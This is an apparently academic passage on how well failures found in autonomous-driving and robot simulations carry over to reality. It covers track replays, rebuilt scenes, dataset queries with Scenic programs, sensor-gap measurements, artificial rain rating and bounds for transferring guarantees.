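Replaying simulated failures with the real system shows what share of them are false alarms. It can't show how many real failures the search missed, because those scenes passed in simulation. If a simulator doesn't draw glare, every failure found in it could recur in reality, and the search would still miss every failure that glare causes.

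Even if only a small share of the scenes that pass in simulation fail in reality, they can make up much of the real failures, because most scenes pass in simulation. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 scenes fail in simulation and 150 of those also fail in reality. If 1% of the other 9,800 scenes fail in reality, simulation misses 98 failures, or about 40% of all real failures. To rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence, testers would need to run about 300 of the scenes that passed in simulation in the real world and see no failures.

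### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested both kinds of scene with a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They built a digital twin, or detailed virtual copy, of part of the site for the driving simulator LGSVL. They drove around the site and recorded hundreds of gigabytes of lidar, camera and location data. They then turned the lidar points into a 3D model of the road surface, kerbs and buildings, and covered it with textures from tens of thousands of photographs. The open-source driving software Apollo controlled both the simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln MKZ.

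In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. The Scenic program fixed the starting positions and the pedestrian's walking speed of 1 metre per second. It drew three parameters uniformly from these ranges:

- The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car.
- The pedestrian walks 4 to 7 metres before stopping.
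- The pause lasts 1 to 3 seconds.

The specification, G(distance > 2.5 m), required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The car's centre is 2.1 metres from its front bumper and 0.95 metres from its sides, so a pedestrian 2 metres from the centre could be under the bumper or about a metre from the door.

VerifAI simulated 1,294 cases, and 2% violated the specification. A run on the track took 10 to 15 minutes, so driving all 1,294 would have taken about 270 hours. Fremont and colleagues chose seven to run there. F1 and F2 had failed in simulation. M1, M2 and M3 had passed but were close to failing cases in the parameter space, and S1 and S2 had passed and were surrounded by other passing cases. None of the seven came from a second group of failing cases, in which the pedestrian set off late, because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce them.

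On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a small platform. The platform couldn't start automatically after a set delay, so the researchers started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand. Setup took eight people half a day, and the test runs took another half day.

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
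|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

In the first run of F1, the car braked, repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood still, and finally hit it. This was the only collision. The 23 runs give the following agreement table, with 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals:

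| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Same result as in simulation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 | 62.5% | 24% to 91% |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 | 93.3% | 68% to 99.8% |

The intervals are wide, but they should be wider still because they treat the runs as independent. All eight runs in the upper row come from F1 and F2, so they provide little evidence about other failing cases. The simulator's results were still informative. If they were unrelated to what happens on the track, there would be less than a 1% chance that five or more of the six unsafe runs would come from F1 and F2.

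It would be a mistake to read the table downwards and conclude that the simulator misses one in six real failures. The researchers ran F1 and F2 far more often than the scenario would produce such cases. In the scenario, 2% of cases fail in simulation and 98% pass, so with the rates from the track

> unsafe in both: 0.02 × 5/8 = 1.25%, and unsafe only in reality: 0.98 × 1/15 = 6.5%.

On these figures, 84% of all unsafe runs would come from cases that passed in simulation. This is probably too high, because the only unsafe run from a passing case was a run of M3, which the researchers had deliberately picked from near the failing cases. But 15 runs are too few to correct the estimate. Across the interval for the lower row, the share of unsafe runs that come from passing cases ranges from 12% to 96%.

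M3 also shows that a large margin in simulation can be misleading. The simulated car stayed 5.85 metres away from the pedestrian, further than in S1, so the robustness value did not indicate a risk, but the nearby failing cases did.

### Simulating the track runs again

Some of the differences came from the experiment, not from the simulator. For example, the dummy set off slightly too early or too late, and GPS errors shifted the car's starting position. For four runs with accurate position data, Fremont and colleagues therefore worked out from the recordings which parameter values had occurred on the track, simulated those, and repeated each simulation five times.

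To compare two trajectories x and y, they used the Skorokhod distance. It lets one trajectory run a little faster or slower so that the two match better, and then takes the worst remaining difference in either time or place:

> distance = minimum over r of max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest ‖x(t) − y(r(t))‖ ),

where r assigns to each time in x a time in y, without changing the order. Two trajectories that are identical except for a delay of one second, or for a single point that is one metre off, have a distance of 1.

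| Track run | Track against simulation | Simulations against each other |
|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 |
| F1, run 1 (the collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 |

(The seven cases don't include an S3, so the label is probably a mistake.) A second measure, which averages the difference between track and simulation over the whole run, was only 0.9 to 1.4. So the trajectories were similar most of the time but several metres or seconds apart at the worst point. The simulated car visibly turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator didn't correctly model a slight uphill slope.

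Fremont and colleagues chose the Skorokhod distance because a small value would let them transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the track. If the car's simulated and real trajectories are at most δ apart, the real car may be δ metres closer to the pedestrian's path. It may also arrive δ seconds earlier or later, and the pedestrian walks up to δ metres in that time. The real distance could therefore be up to 2δ smaller than the simulated one. With δ = 5, the simulated car would have to stay 12.5 metres away to guarantee 2.5 metres on the track, but it came within 6 metres of the pedestrian in all seven cases. They conclude that the simulator was good enough to produce qualitatively similar runs, but not to derive guarantees for the real car from simulation alone.

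The last column raises a different problem. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation must come from Apollo or from the connection between the two programs. A single case can therefore pass in one simulation and fail in the next, and a disagreement with the track doesn't necessarily mean that the simulator is wrong. If a case fails with probability p in both worlds, one simulated and one real run agree with probability

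> p² + (1 − p)²,

which is only 50% for p = 0.5. Suppose that F1 and F2 fail in 62.5% of runs both in the simulator and on the track. The researchers would have picked them because one simulation happened to fail, and then seen the observed 62.5% on the track, even with a perfect simulator. Separating the two explanations would take several simulations of each case and a comparison of how often each fails. For the repeated simulations, the paper reports how far apart the trajectories were, but not how often the car came too close.

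### One perception failure

Fremont and colleagues replayed the track recordings to find the causes of the six unsafe runs. They attributed four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In a fifth run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. They attributed only the collision to perception, because Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

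One event is almost no evidence of whether perception failures in simulation recur in the real world. The researchers did not blame perception for any unsafe run among the other three runs of F1, so the failure did not recur from one track run to the next. They diagnosed only the track runs, so it is unknown whether Apollo also missed the simulated pedestrian in F1. The simulation and the track may have produced the same result for different reasons.

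The 62.5% figure therefore mostly concerns planning errors, which depend on where the car and the pedestrian are at each moment. A simulator can reproduce these errors without realistic sensor data. Apollo's perception on this car used lidar, so the study also provides no evidence about rendered camera images.

### Rebuilding a rendered scene

Testing a perception component alone is much simpler than testing a car, because it's enough to rebuild the simulated scene, photograph it, and run the component on both the rendered image and the photograph. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) includes an early physical check of failures found in simulation. Its software renders 3D models of everyday objects in many poses and surroundings and records which images a network gets wrong. The paper reports that the weaknesses found this way correspond to failures in the physical world.

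Their paper also illustrates why a rendered image has to be compared with a photograph of the same object. The network ResNet-18 recognised a rendered bowl on a white background 17.5% of the time, but 84% of the bowls in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It recognised a rendered lemon 100% of the time, and 76% of the lemons in ImageNet. These figures don't measure how realistic the rendering is, because each rendered score comes from a single 3D model. If that model is an unusual bowl, a photograph of the same bowl might be just as hard to recognise.

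A pattern of failures is sometimes easier to check in the real world than an individual scene. Leclerc and colleagues found that the network recognised a coffee mug less often when its inside was visible. Someone could test this by photographing real mugs from above and from the side, without recreating any of the rendered scenes.

Sorokin and Friedl took 53 rendered scenes from their tests of car interiors and recreated them one by one in a real vehicle, with three people as drivers, a doll as the baby, and real phones, drinks and a child seat. This took up to six hours, or about seven minutes per scene. Three people who had not worked on the project compared each photograph with its rendering and judged, by majority vote, that all 53 pairs showed the same scene.

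The study drew its scenes at random from both failing and passing tests, so unlike a replay of failures, it could in principle fill all four cells of the table. The tests came from runs of a lightweight BMW prototype, which then answered questions about the photographs. Because its answers vary, the researchers asked it about each photograph three times and kept the most common answer to each question.

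They report an agreement rate of 89%. They counted it for individual answers, not for scenes or failures:

> agreement = (answers right on both pictures + answers wrong on both) / all answers.

If all 12 features, such as the seat belt and the driver's mood, count for each of the 53 pairs, there are 636 comparisons, and the results differ in about 70. Most of the agreement can come from easy questions that the prototype gets right on both pictures. These invented counts both give 89%:

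| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 566 | 526 |
| Wrong on both | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong only on the rendered picture | 49 | 35 |
| Wrong only on the photograph | 21 | 35 |
| Share of simulated errors that recur | 0% | 53% |

Sorokin and Friedl conclude that failures found in simulation largely transfer to the physical world. That may be true, but it can't be inferred from the agreement rate, which would be the same if none of the failures transferred. They sorted the answers into the four outcomes, so they could use their own data to calculate the share of simulated errors that recur. The share of whole scenes with the same result is just as uncertain, because the 70 differences could be concentrated in six scenes or spread over all 53.

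When the researchers repeated identical inputs, the prototype's answers were only slightly more than 90% consistent, so the comparison could not be expected to show 100% agreement. Taking the majority of three answers reduces this variation, but some of the 70 differences are probably unrelated to rendering.

For questions about the driver's mood and gender and about phones, the results differed in only about 2% of cases. They differed more often for half-hidden luggage and for black seat belts on black shirts. Style transfer, which applies the style of one picture to another, made the rendered pictures look more like photographs and raised the agreement rate by 2.6%. The researchers suggest that objects that are hard to see in reality also became hard to see in the altered pictures. They decided against image generators because these sometimes moved the driver's arms or the camera, so the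 picture no longer matched the scene parameters.

### Searching recordings for the same scene

Rebuilding a busy intersection is much more work than rebuilding a car interior, but a car with cameras may already have recorded a similar scene. Data sets such as nuScenes contain street images labelled with each object's position, heading and type. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, search such labels for scenes that match a Scenic program. The tester describes the scenes where the component failed in simulation, retrieves the matching recordings, and runs the component on them. The following experiments used nuScenes recordings made in Boston.

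A label matches a program if the program can generate a scene in which each object has its own counterpart in the label, with the same values for all the features that both contain. The label may contain more objects, so a program with two cars also matches an image with two such cars and a cyclist.

The algorithm checks this as follows.

1. It pairs each object in the program with a different object in the label.
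2. It sorts the features by dependency, as Scenic does with specifiers.
3. For each feature in turn, an SMT solver checks whether the program could produce the value in the label. If so, the algorithm fixes that value and moves on.
4. If a check fails, it tries another pairing, and skips all pairings that contain the combination that has already failed.
5. Once all features fit, it checks the program's `require` conditions.

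Some features have to be checked together. For example, if a program picks a random spot on the kerb and places two cars relative to it, the label doesn't include the spot, so the solver has to find a single spot consistent with both cars' positions.

Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns "yes" exactly when the label matches, provided that the solver's answers are correct. The proof covers a large part of Scenic, but not programs that use arbitrary Python code. The assumption about the solver is an idealisation, because no solver can decide every formula with sines and arctangents. Their solver, dReal, either proves that there is no solution or returns an approximate one.

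An exact scenario definition can be too strict to match real traffic. By default, Scenic aligns a car's heading with the road, so a real car that is two degrees off doesn't match unless the tester builds a tolerance into the program. Kim and colleagues, for example, let cars deviate by up to 15 degrees in two of their scenarios.

The definition of a match also ignores probabilities. A scene that the program would almost never generate matches just as well as a typical one, so the matching recordings don't follow the distribution that scenario P defines. A failure rate measured on them is the rate for the matching scenes that the recording cars happened to encounter.

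For the test, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 700 images with at most four objects each. Three people searched them for five kinds of scene, and the researchers kept only the images on which all three agreed.

| Scene | Found by people | Found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing the ego car's path | 5 | 7 |
| Ego car driving against traffic | 0 | 2 |
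| Two vehicles in each direction | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had found. Of the 16 additional pedestrian images it returned, the people had overlooked eight. The other eight were wrong because of label errors. For example, a label placed a pedestrian in the intersection when the image showed them on the pavement. The theorem still holds in these cases because it concerns the labels, but a tester would be running the component on the wrong scenes.

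The algorithm took 7 to 40 minutes per scenario, so at least 68 minutes for all five, while a person took about an hour on average. Its advantage is that nobody has to look at the images, which matters more as the number of images grows.

If none of 700 random images match the scene, the tester can be 95% confident that the scene makes up less than 0.43% of such images. The team still doesn't know whether the failure recurs in the real world, but it knows which scenes to record next. Failures in rare scenes are the most likely to go unchecked in this way.

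### Parameters that the labels don't contain

The algorithm ignores any feature in the program that isn't in the labels. The labels in this test had only position, heading and type, so the query can't filter by colour, weather or time of day. In one VerifAI scene, for example, a network failed to detect traffic cones in front of an orange vehicle. The query for that scene would return vehicles of every colour in that position. If 2% of them were orange, 50 matching recordings would include one orange vehicle on average, and the component might detect the cones in the other 49. The tester could easily conclude that the simulated failure was a false alarm.

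The remedy is to add the missing feature to the labels, at least for the recordings that the query returns, before judging the result. A person can label colour in a few seconds per image, and a parameter such as the sun's height can be calculated from the recording time and location.

Kim and colleagues present their method only as a check on simulated failures, but a tester could also use the algorithm to look for failures that simulation missed. The tester would write a program for scenes that passed in simulation and run the component on the matching recordings. In either use, recordings can test only the component, not the whole vehicle, because a recording doesn't change in response to the vehicle's actions.

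### Matching scenes that unfold in time

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from single images to video. The labels must now also include what each object is doing at each moment, such as following its lane or turning left. A prediction model supplies these actions, and it may list several for one moment when the prediction is uncertain.

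The algorithm translates each behaviour in the Scenic program into a state machine, a diagram of possible actions and the conditions for switching between them. One program describes a car that follows its lane and changes lanes when a stationary car ahead is closer than a random threshold between 1 and 15 metres. The recording doesn't contain the threshold, so the algorithm allows any action consistent with some threshold in that range. The car must therefore be following its lane when the stationary car is 20 metres away, but it may be doing either at 10 metres. The recording matches if the car's actions fit the program for m consecutive time steps, where the tester chooses m. If m is 1, the query returns many irrelevant videos because a single fitting time step is enough.

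Kim and colleagues prove for this version too that the answer is "yes" exactly when there is a match of length m, assuming the translation into state machines is correct. To keep the state machines simple, they exclude programs that store values in variables, so a behaviour can't depend on earlier observations.

In a test with four scenarios and five videos each, the algorithm was right on 16 of 20 videos. GPT-4o got 12 right and Claude 3.5 got 9, but both models are long out of date, and a lead of four videos in 20 could be due to chance. The models also had to point out the right objects in the video. The algorithm's four mistakes again came from the labels. In one video, the prediction model labeled a car as switching from a left turn to a right turn while it was turning left.

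Both versions have to search through pairings of objects in the program with objects in the recording, which limits how many objects they can handle. With eight of each, there are 8! = 40,320 pairings, and the algorithm didn't finish within the 10-second limit. Neither study ran a perception component on the recordings it found, so they show that a tester can find the right recordings but not how many simulated perception failures recur in them.

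### Failures that turned up in the field

In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) studied how ANYbotics, which makes a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites, uses simulated failures in its daily work. They adapted a search tool, originally written for drones, that moves, resizes and rotates obstacles until the robot's navigation software fails. The tool generated 429 simulated tests against one experimental algorithm. That algorithm reached its goal in 40.3% of them, and a newer one did so in 71.2%.

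The company's engineers then used the tool for six months on five versions of their own software. The results are confidential, so the evidence on whether failures recur comes from a survey of eight engineers. Half had no concerns about the gap between simulator and reality, and the rest had only marginal ones. One wrote that they had never seen a failure that the tool hadn't already produced.

However, field tests of the released software during the same period revealed two new types of failure, and the team then asked for simulated tests aimed at them. Replaying simulated failures can't uncover failures that the simulation missed, and the engineers found these only because they also tested the robot in the real world. The paper doesn't give the number of field tests, so a rate can't be calculated.

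The survey is weaker evidence than the track runs or the rebuilt car interiors. Only three of the eight engineers had used the tool, and only one worked on perception. Khatiri and colleagues also did not compare individual scenes in simulation and reality, whereas Badithela and colleagues did so with pairs of robot-arm tests.

The engineers' remaining worries were mostly about perception. The simulated sensors had too little noise, and the obstacles were plain boxes and cylinders, which are rare on a factory floor. The navigation algorithm uses a simplified map that the robot's software builds from the sensor data, and this map hides many differences between the simulator and reality. Khatiri and colleagues therefore recommend using simulation to find flaws in the navigation algorithm and saving physical tests for scenes where perception is likely to get worse.

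## How rendered sensor data differ from real data, and whether the difference can be bounded

The ANYbotics engineers had more doubts about simulated perception than about simulated navigation, and people who test self-driving cars make a similar distinction. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. They said that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may still be unsuitable for testing perception, and they named sensor behaviour, materials, reflections, lighting and shadows as the difficult parts. Seven of the nine came from the researchers' own contacts, and all of them described experience rather than measurements, so the interviews don't show how much simulated data differ from real data.

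To measure it, we need a symbol for the other side of the comparison. Let h(s) be the data that a real sensor records in scene s. A search or a proof deals with f(g(s)), but on the road the component produces f(h(s)). (Strictly, h also depends on things that s leaves out, so two photographs of the same scene never agree exactly.)

### Five parts of the gap

Light or radio waves leave a source, bounce off surfaces, pass through air and perhaps rain, and reach a sensor, which sends its data to the perception component after a short delay. A simulator simplifies each of these steps, and the effect depends on the sensor.

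| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | colour, texture, wear | how much laser light a surface returns | metal or not, shape |
| Path of the light or waves | shadows, glare, reflections | glass and mirrors | echoes that arrive by way of the road or a guard rail |
| Sensor | noise, exposure, lens distortion | missing points, beam pattern | coarse resolution |
| Rain | low contrast, drops on the lens | weak echoes, false points | some clutter, a small loss of signal |
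| Timing | exposure and transfer | objects move during a sweep | objects move between measurements |

For a lidar, materials can decide whether an object appears at all. The strength of the echo is roughly proportional to

> R · cos θ · e^(−2αd) / d²,

where R is the share of light that the surface reflects, θ the angle at which the beam strikes it, d the distance, and α the loss per metre in rain or fog. The lidar reports a point only if the echo is strong enough. Suppose it can detect a surface with R = 50% from up to 150 metres in clear air. A black car with R = 5% returns a tenth of that echo, so the lidar loses it beyond 150/√10, or about 47 metres. A simulator that gives every car the same paint will draw points on the black car at 100 metres, where the real lidar records none.

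Camera images are noisier at night relative to their brightness. A pixel's photon count N fluctuates by about √N, which is 1% of the count for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. If the renderer leaves this noise out, its daylight images are nearly right but its night images are much too clean.

Timing can change a test result even when every image is perfect. In the earlier braking example, the car travelled at 8 metres per second and passed the test with half a metre to spare. An extra delay of 63 milliseconds before braking would use up that margin. One of the practitioners also pointed out that a network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the vehicle's computer, which has limited speed and memory.

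To find out how much each part contributes, a tester can replace the simplified steps one at a time. If g₁ is the renderer with the first step improved, g₂ with the first two, and so on up to gₖ, then

> f(h(s)) − f(g(s)) = [f(g₁(s)) − f(g(s))] + [f(g₂(s)) − f(g₁(s))] + … + [f(h(s)) − f(gₖ(s))].

The share of the error attributed to each step depends on the order of the steps. If a network's distance estimate is wrong only when the image is both dark and noisy, the whole error is attributed to whichever step the tester adds second. Switching off X-Plane's shadows in the TaxiNet study was a replacement of this kind inside the simulator, but the last term always requires real data.

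### Three kinds of measurement

*Image statistics* compare g(s) with h(s) without involving the component. A common one is structural similarity (SSIM). For two image patches x and y with mean brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σ(x, y), it is

> SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σ(x, y) + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. But two photographs of the same gravel, taken a few centimetres apart, can score close to 0 because the stones no longer line up. A low score therefore needs a comparison with the score that two real images of the scene achieve. The Fréchet inception distance avoids matched pairs. It passes a collection of real images and a collection of rendered ones through a network and measures how far apart their internal features are on average and in spread, so it gives no information about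 any single scene.

*Output comparisons* run the component on matched pairs of rendered and real data and compare f(g(s)) with f(h(s)). *Behaviour comparisons* drive the whole vehicle in simulation and in reality and compare its paths or the test verdicts.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* surveys 235 studies, of which 107 compare sensor data or perception results, 96 driving behaviour, 37 vehicle dynamics and 34 safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 report measures from at least two of these four groups, and three report all four. According to the survey, a difference in the data may change the driving, which may in turn change the test verdict. Each effect needs its own evidence, because better images can leave the driving unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse a verdict near a braking threshold. The studies also cover sensors unevenly, with 56 on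 camera perception, 23 on lidar, ten on radar and 16 on combinations.

### Looking real and working like real data

A network responds to some differences between images far more than to others. Let δ = h(s) − g(s) be the difference in brightness at every pixel. If δ is small, the output changes by about

> f(h(s)) − f(g(s)) ≈ ∇f · δ,

where ∇f lists how strongly the output depends on each pixel. A sky that is 50 brightness levels too light has no effect if ∇f is zero there. Now suppose that a distance estimate changes by 0.01 millimetres per brightness level at each of a million pixels. An error of one level at every pixel, which nobody would notice, could then shift the estimate by 10 metres if all the errors pushed it in the same direction. Random errors mostly cancel. Systematic ones, such as missing noise or a road surface that is too smooth, occur in every rendered image and may not.

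People judge a picture by things such as whether the objects have the right shape and position. Three people agreed that all 53 of Sorokin and Friedl's rebuilt car interiors showed the same scene as the rendering, but the tested prototype gave different answers in about 11% of the comparisons, partly because its answers varied anyway.

The size of the gap therefore depends on f as well as g. A renderer that is good enough for one detector may be poor for another, and retraining a detector can widen or narrow the gap even if the renderer stays the same.

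### A model car in four settings

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced simulation with reality step by step. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles in four settings:

- Everything is simulated.
- A real car drives on the real track but receives rendered sensor data for its current position.
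- A real car receives real sensor data, into which a program blends rendered obstacles.
- Everything is real.

A motion-capture system tracked the car and the obstacles. Its average error in measuring a known distance was 0.4 millimetres, so the rendered and real scenes matched closely in position.

The researchers tested two driving systems. One is a network, trained on nearly 180,000 samples from the real car, that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The other uses a depth sensor as a lidar, groups its points into obstacles with a fixed algorithm, and plans a path around them. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

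| | Simulated | Real car, rendered data | Real car, blended data | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, second room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
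| Depth sensor, second room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, the car left the track in every run where the camera network received rendered images, even when the car itself was real. The simulated vehicle dynamics therefore can't be the only cause. The rendered images are the likely cause, even though the simulator used 48-megapixel photographs of the real floor as textures and copied the lane markings. In the second room, the same network failed in every real run and in no simulated run. With the same renderer and network, simulation gave false alarms in the first room and missed real failures in the second, so a tester couldn't correct for the gap by adding a safety margin in one direction.

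With the depth sensor, the simulation missed failures that occurred in real runs. The planner failed in four of eight real runs with the sensor, but in none of eight when Lambertenghi and colleagues gave it the true obstacle positions, which points to perception as the cause. A difference this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so this evidence is weaker than the camera result.

Blended data reproduced the real number of failures in every row, but most of each blended image comes from the real camera, so the result is little evidence about rendering a whole scene. The image statistics have the same limitation. In the obstacle tests, SSIM with the real images was 0.21 for fully rendered images and 0.93 for blended ones, mainly because the blended ones had a real background. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the statistic. Normalised mutual information, which measures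 how well the brightness in one image predicts the brightness in the other, was 0.86 for the fully rendered images and 0.94 for the blended ones.

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared driving behaviour using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back. For the camera network on the hard course, the distance from the real path was 3.25 metres in simulation, 3.55 metres with a real car and rendered data, and 0.30 metres with blended data. The results table does not include the distance between two real runs, so 0.30 metres may be no more than normal variation.

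The researchers note that their car was small, their tracks were simple and their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have enlarged the gap. Blending also requires a real car in a real room, so the tester controls only the virtual obstacles, not the lighting or the background.

### Rain from nozzles

Some test sites keep the real sensor and simulate rain by spraying water from nozzles. The rain setting on the control panel is then a scene parameter, and as with a renderer, we need to know whether a given value affects a sensor as natural rain of that strength would. The setting alone is a poor guide. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from a German site where settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour produced 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 millimetres per hour.

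Xia and colleagues rate artificial rain along each path that a sensor test might use.

1. They measure the rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. For each point they record the intensity and a table that counts the drops by size and falling speed.
2. They compare each table with natural rain of similar intensity, taken from more than 10,000 one-minute samples that an instrument in Zhengzhou, China, recorded over a year. The comparison uses SSIM and deducts points for drops that natural rain doesn't contain. The result is a realism score w.
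3. For each path, they calculate an equivalent intensity, Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where Rᵢ is now the rain intensity at point i. Points with realistic drops count for more.
4. They calculate an uncertainty from the spread of intensities along the path. They widen it if the drops are unrealistic, and again if a lidar's measurements of a dummy 20 metres away fall outside the range recorded in natural rain.

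The lidar measurements are the number of points on the dummy and their average brightness. The last step multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + βD, where D is the distance from the natural range divided by the width of that range, and the researchers choose β.

| Path | Equivalent intensity (mm/h) | Uncertainty before widening | Uncertainty after widening | Drop realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 8.40 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
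| II | 13.19 | 0.57 | 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 13.03 | 0.64 | 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.54 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 5.48 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.28 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

All six paths use the same "drizzle" setting, but their equivalent intensities range from 5.5 to 13.2 millimetres per hour. Path V's drops were the most like natural rain, but the lidar recorded clearly more points on the dummy there than in natural rain, so the path's uncertainty more than doubled. Artificial rain, like a rendered image, can therefore look right but have the wrong effect. Xia and colleagues recommend paths IV and VI.

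The researchers tried the method at one site, with one rain setting, one lidar model and one distance, and did not include a detector in the rating. They acknowledge that the lidar data can't confirm the ranking, because the ranking is partly based on those data. The uncertainties are not confidence intervals, since they depend on factors that the researchers chose. The idea would also suit rendered rain. X-Plane's rain levels are percentages without a physical unit, so a tester could look for the natural rain intensity at which real images affect a network as much as images rendered at 25% rain do.

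### The transfer argument and its weak points

If nobody can remove the gap, a limit on its size might be enough. Suppose a component estimates a distance whose true value is d(s), and the specification allows an error of up to τ. Suppose also that for every s in S

> |f(h(s)) − f(g(s))| ≤ ε,

and that a proof shows the error on rendered data to be at most τ − ε. Then

> |f(h(s)) − d(s)| ≤ |f(h(s)) − f(g(s))| + |f(g(s)) − d(s)| ≤ ε + (τ − ε) = τ,

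so the specification also holds for real data. With Serrano and colleagues' tolerance of 0.25 metres for lane markings and ε = 0.1, the proof would have to establish 0.15 metres on the rendered images.

The same reasoning applies to robustness values. The rules for ρ use only differences from a constant, changes of sign, minima and maxima. If every quantity differs by at most ε between the simulated and real runs at every moment, none of these steps can make the results differ by more than ε. A simulated run with ρ above ε therefore corresponds to a real run with ρ above zero.

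The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise. Nobody has a formula for h, so ε has to come from matched pairs. Suppose a tester collects 300 pairs, with scenes drawn independently from P, and takes the largest difference as ε. As with 300 runs without a failure, the tester can then be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all scenes under P have a larger difference. This supports the bound for all but about 1% of scenes rather than for every s, and even a complete proof about the renderer can't extend it to every s.

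To cover the scenes between the pairs, the tester would need to know how quickly the difference can change between scenes. If it changed by at most 0.05 metres for every metre that the car ahead moves, pairs at intervals of 2 metres would add only 0.05 metres to the bound, because no scene would be more than 1 metre from a pair. But this limit must also hold for the real images, and the tester has nothing to calculate it from. A network's output can also change abruptly, as when Inception-v3 missed one car among scenes that it classified correctly.

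What remains is a statement about frequencies. A real scene can fail only if its rendered version comes within ε of failing (or fails outright) or if the difference exceeds ε, so

The share of real scenes that fail is at most the share of rendered scenes with a margin of ε or less, plus the share of scenes whose rendered-to-real difference exceeds ε.

If the two shares are 2% and 1%, at most 3% of real scenes fail, as long as real scenes follow the distribution the pairs were drawn from.

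Another problem is that a detector's output can jump. Suppose a detector reports an object if its confidence is at least 0.5. If the confidence is 0.52 on the rendered image and 0.48 on the photograph, the output changes from "car at 20 metres" to nothing. That change can't be measured in metres, so no finite ε covers it. The tester can instead apply the limit to the confidence and require at least 0.5 + ε on rendered images. Every other threshold or comparison between the sensor and the brake needs its own margin too. For example, detectors usually compare overlapping boxes and keep only the one with the highest confidence. If a box at 20 metres scores 0.71 and an overlapping one at 23 metres scores 0.70, a tiny difference between the rendered image and the photograph can reverse their order, and the reported distance jumps by 3 metres. To rule this out, the scores must differ by more than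 2ε, since one can fall by ε while the other rises by ε.

In a closed loop, small differences can also add up. Let eₖ be how far apart the real and simulated cars are after k images, and suppose that

> eₖ₊₁ ≤ a · eₖ + b,

where b is the new deviation that each image adds, and a says whether the controller shrinks an existing deviation or lets it grow. With a = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 10b. With a = 1.02, it can reach 312b after 100 images, which is five seconds at 20 images per second. For b = 1 millimetre, the two limits are 1 centimetre and 31 centimetres. A single ε for individual images thus gives no guarantee for a drive unless the tester also knows how the controller responds. In the GoMentum track study, the distances between real and simulated runs were too large for any useful guarantee.

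### Renderers learned from recordings

Another way to reduce ε is to build the renderer from real data. Neural radiance fields and Gaussian splats reconstruct a place from photographs. Generative world models are networks, usually trained on video, that produce the next images from the previous ones and the car's actions. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* covers 179 studies that try to reduce the gap, of which 41 generate or alter sensor data or scene content. Of these 41, 14 use diffusion models, 12 use generative adversarial networks, and only six use neural fields or splats.

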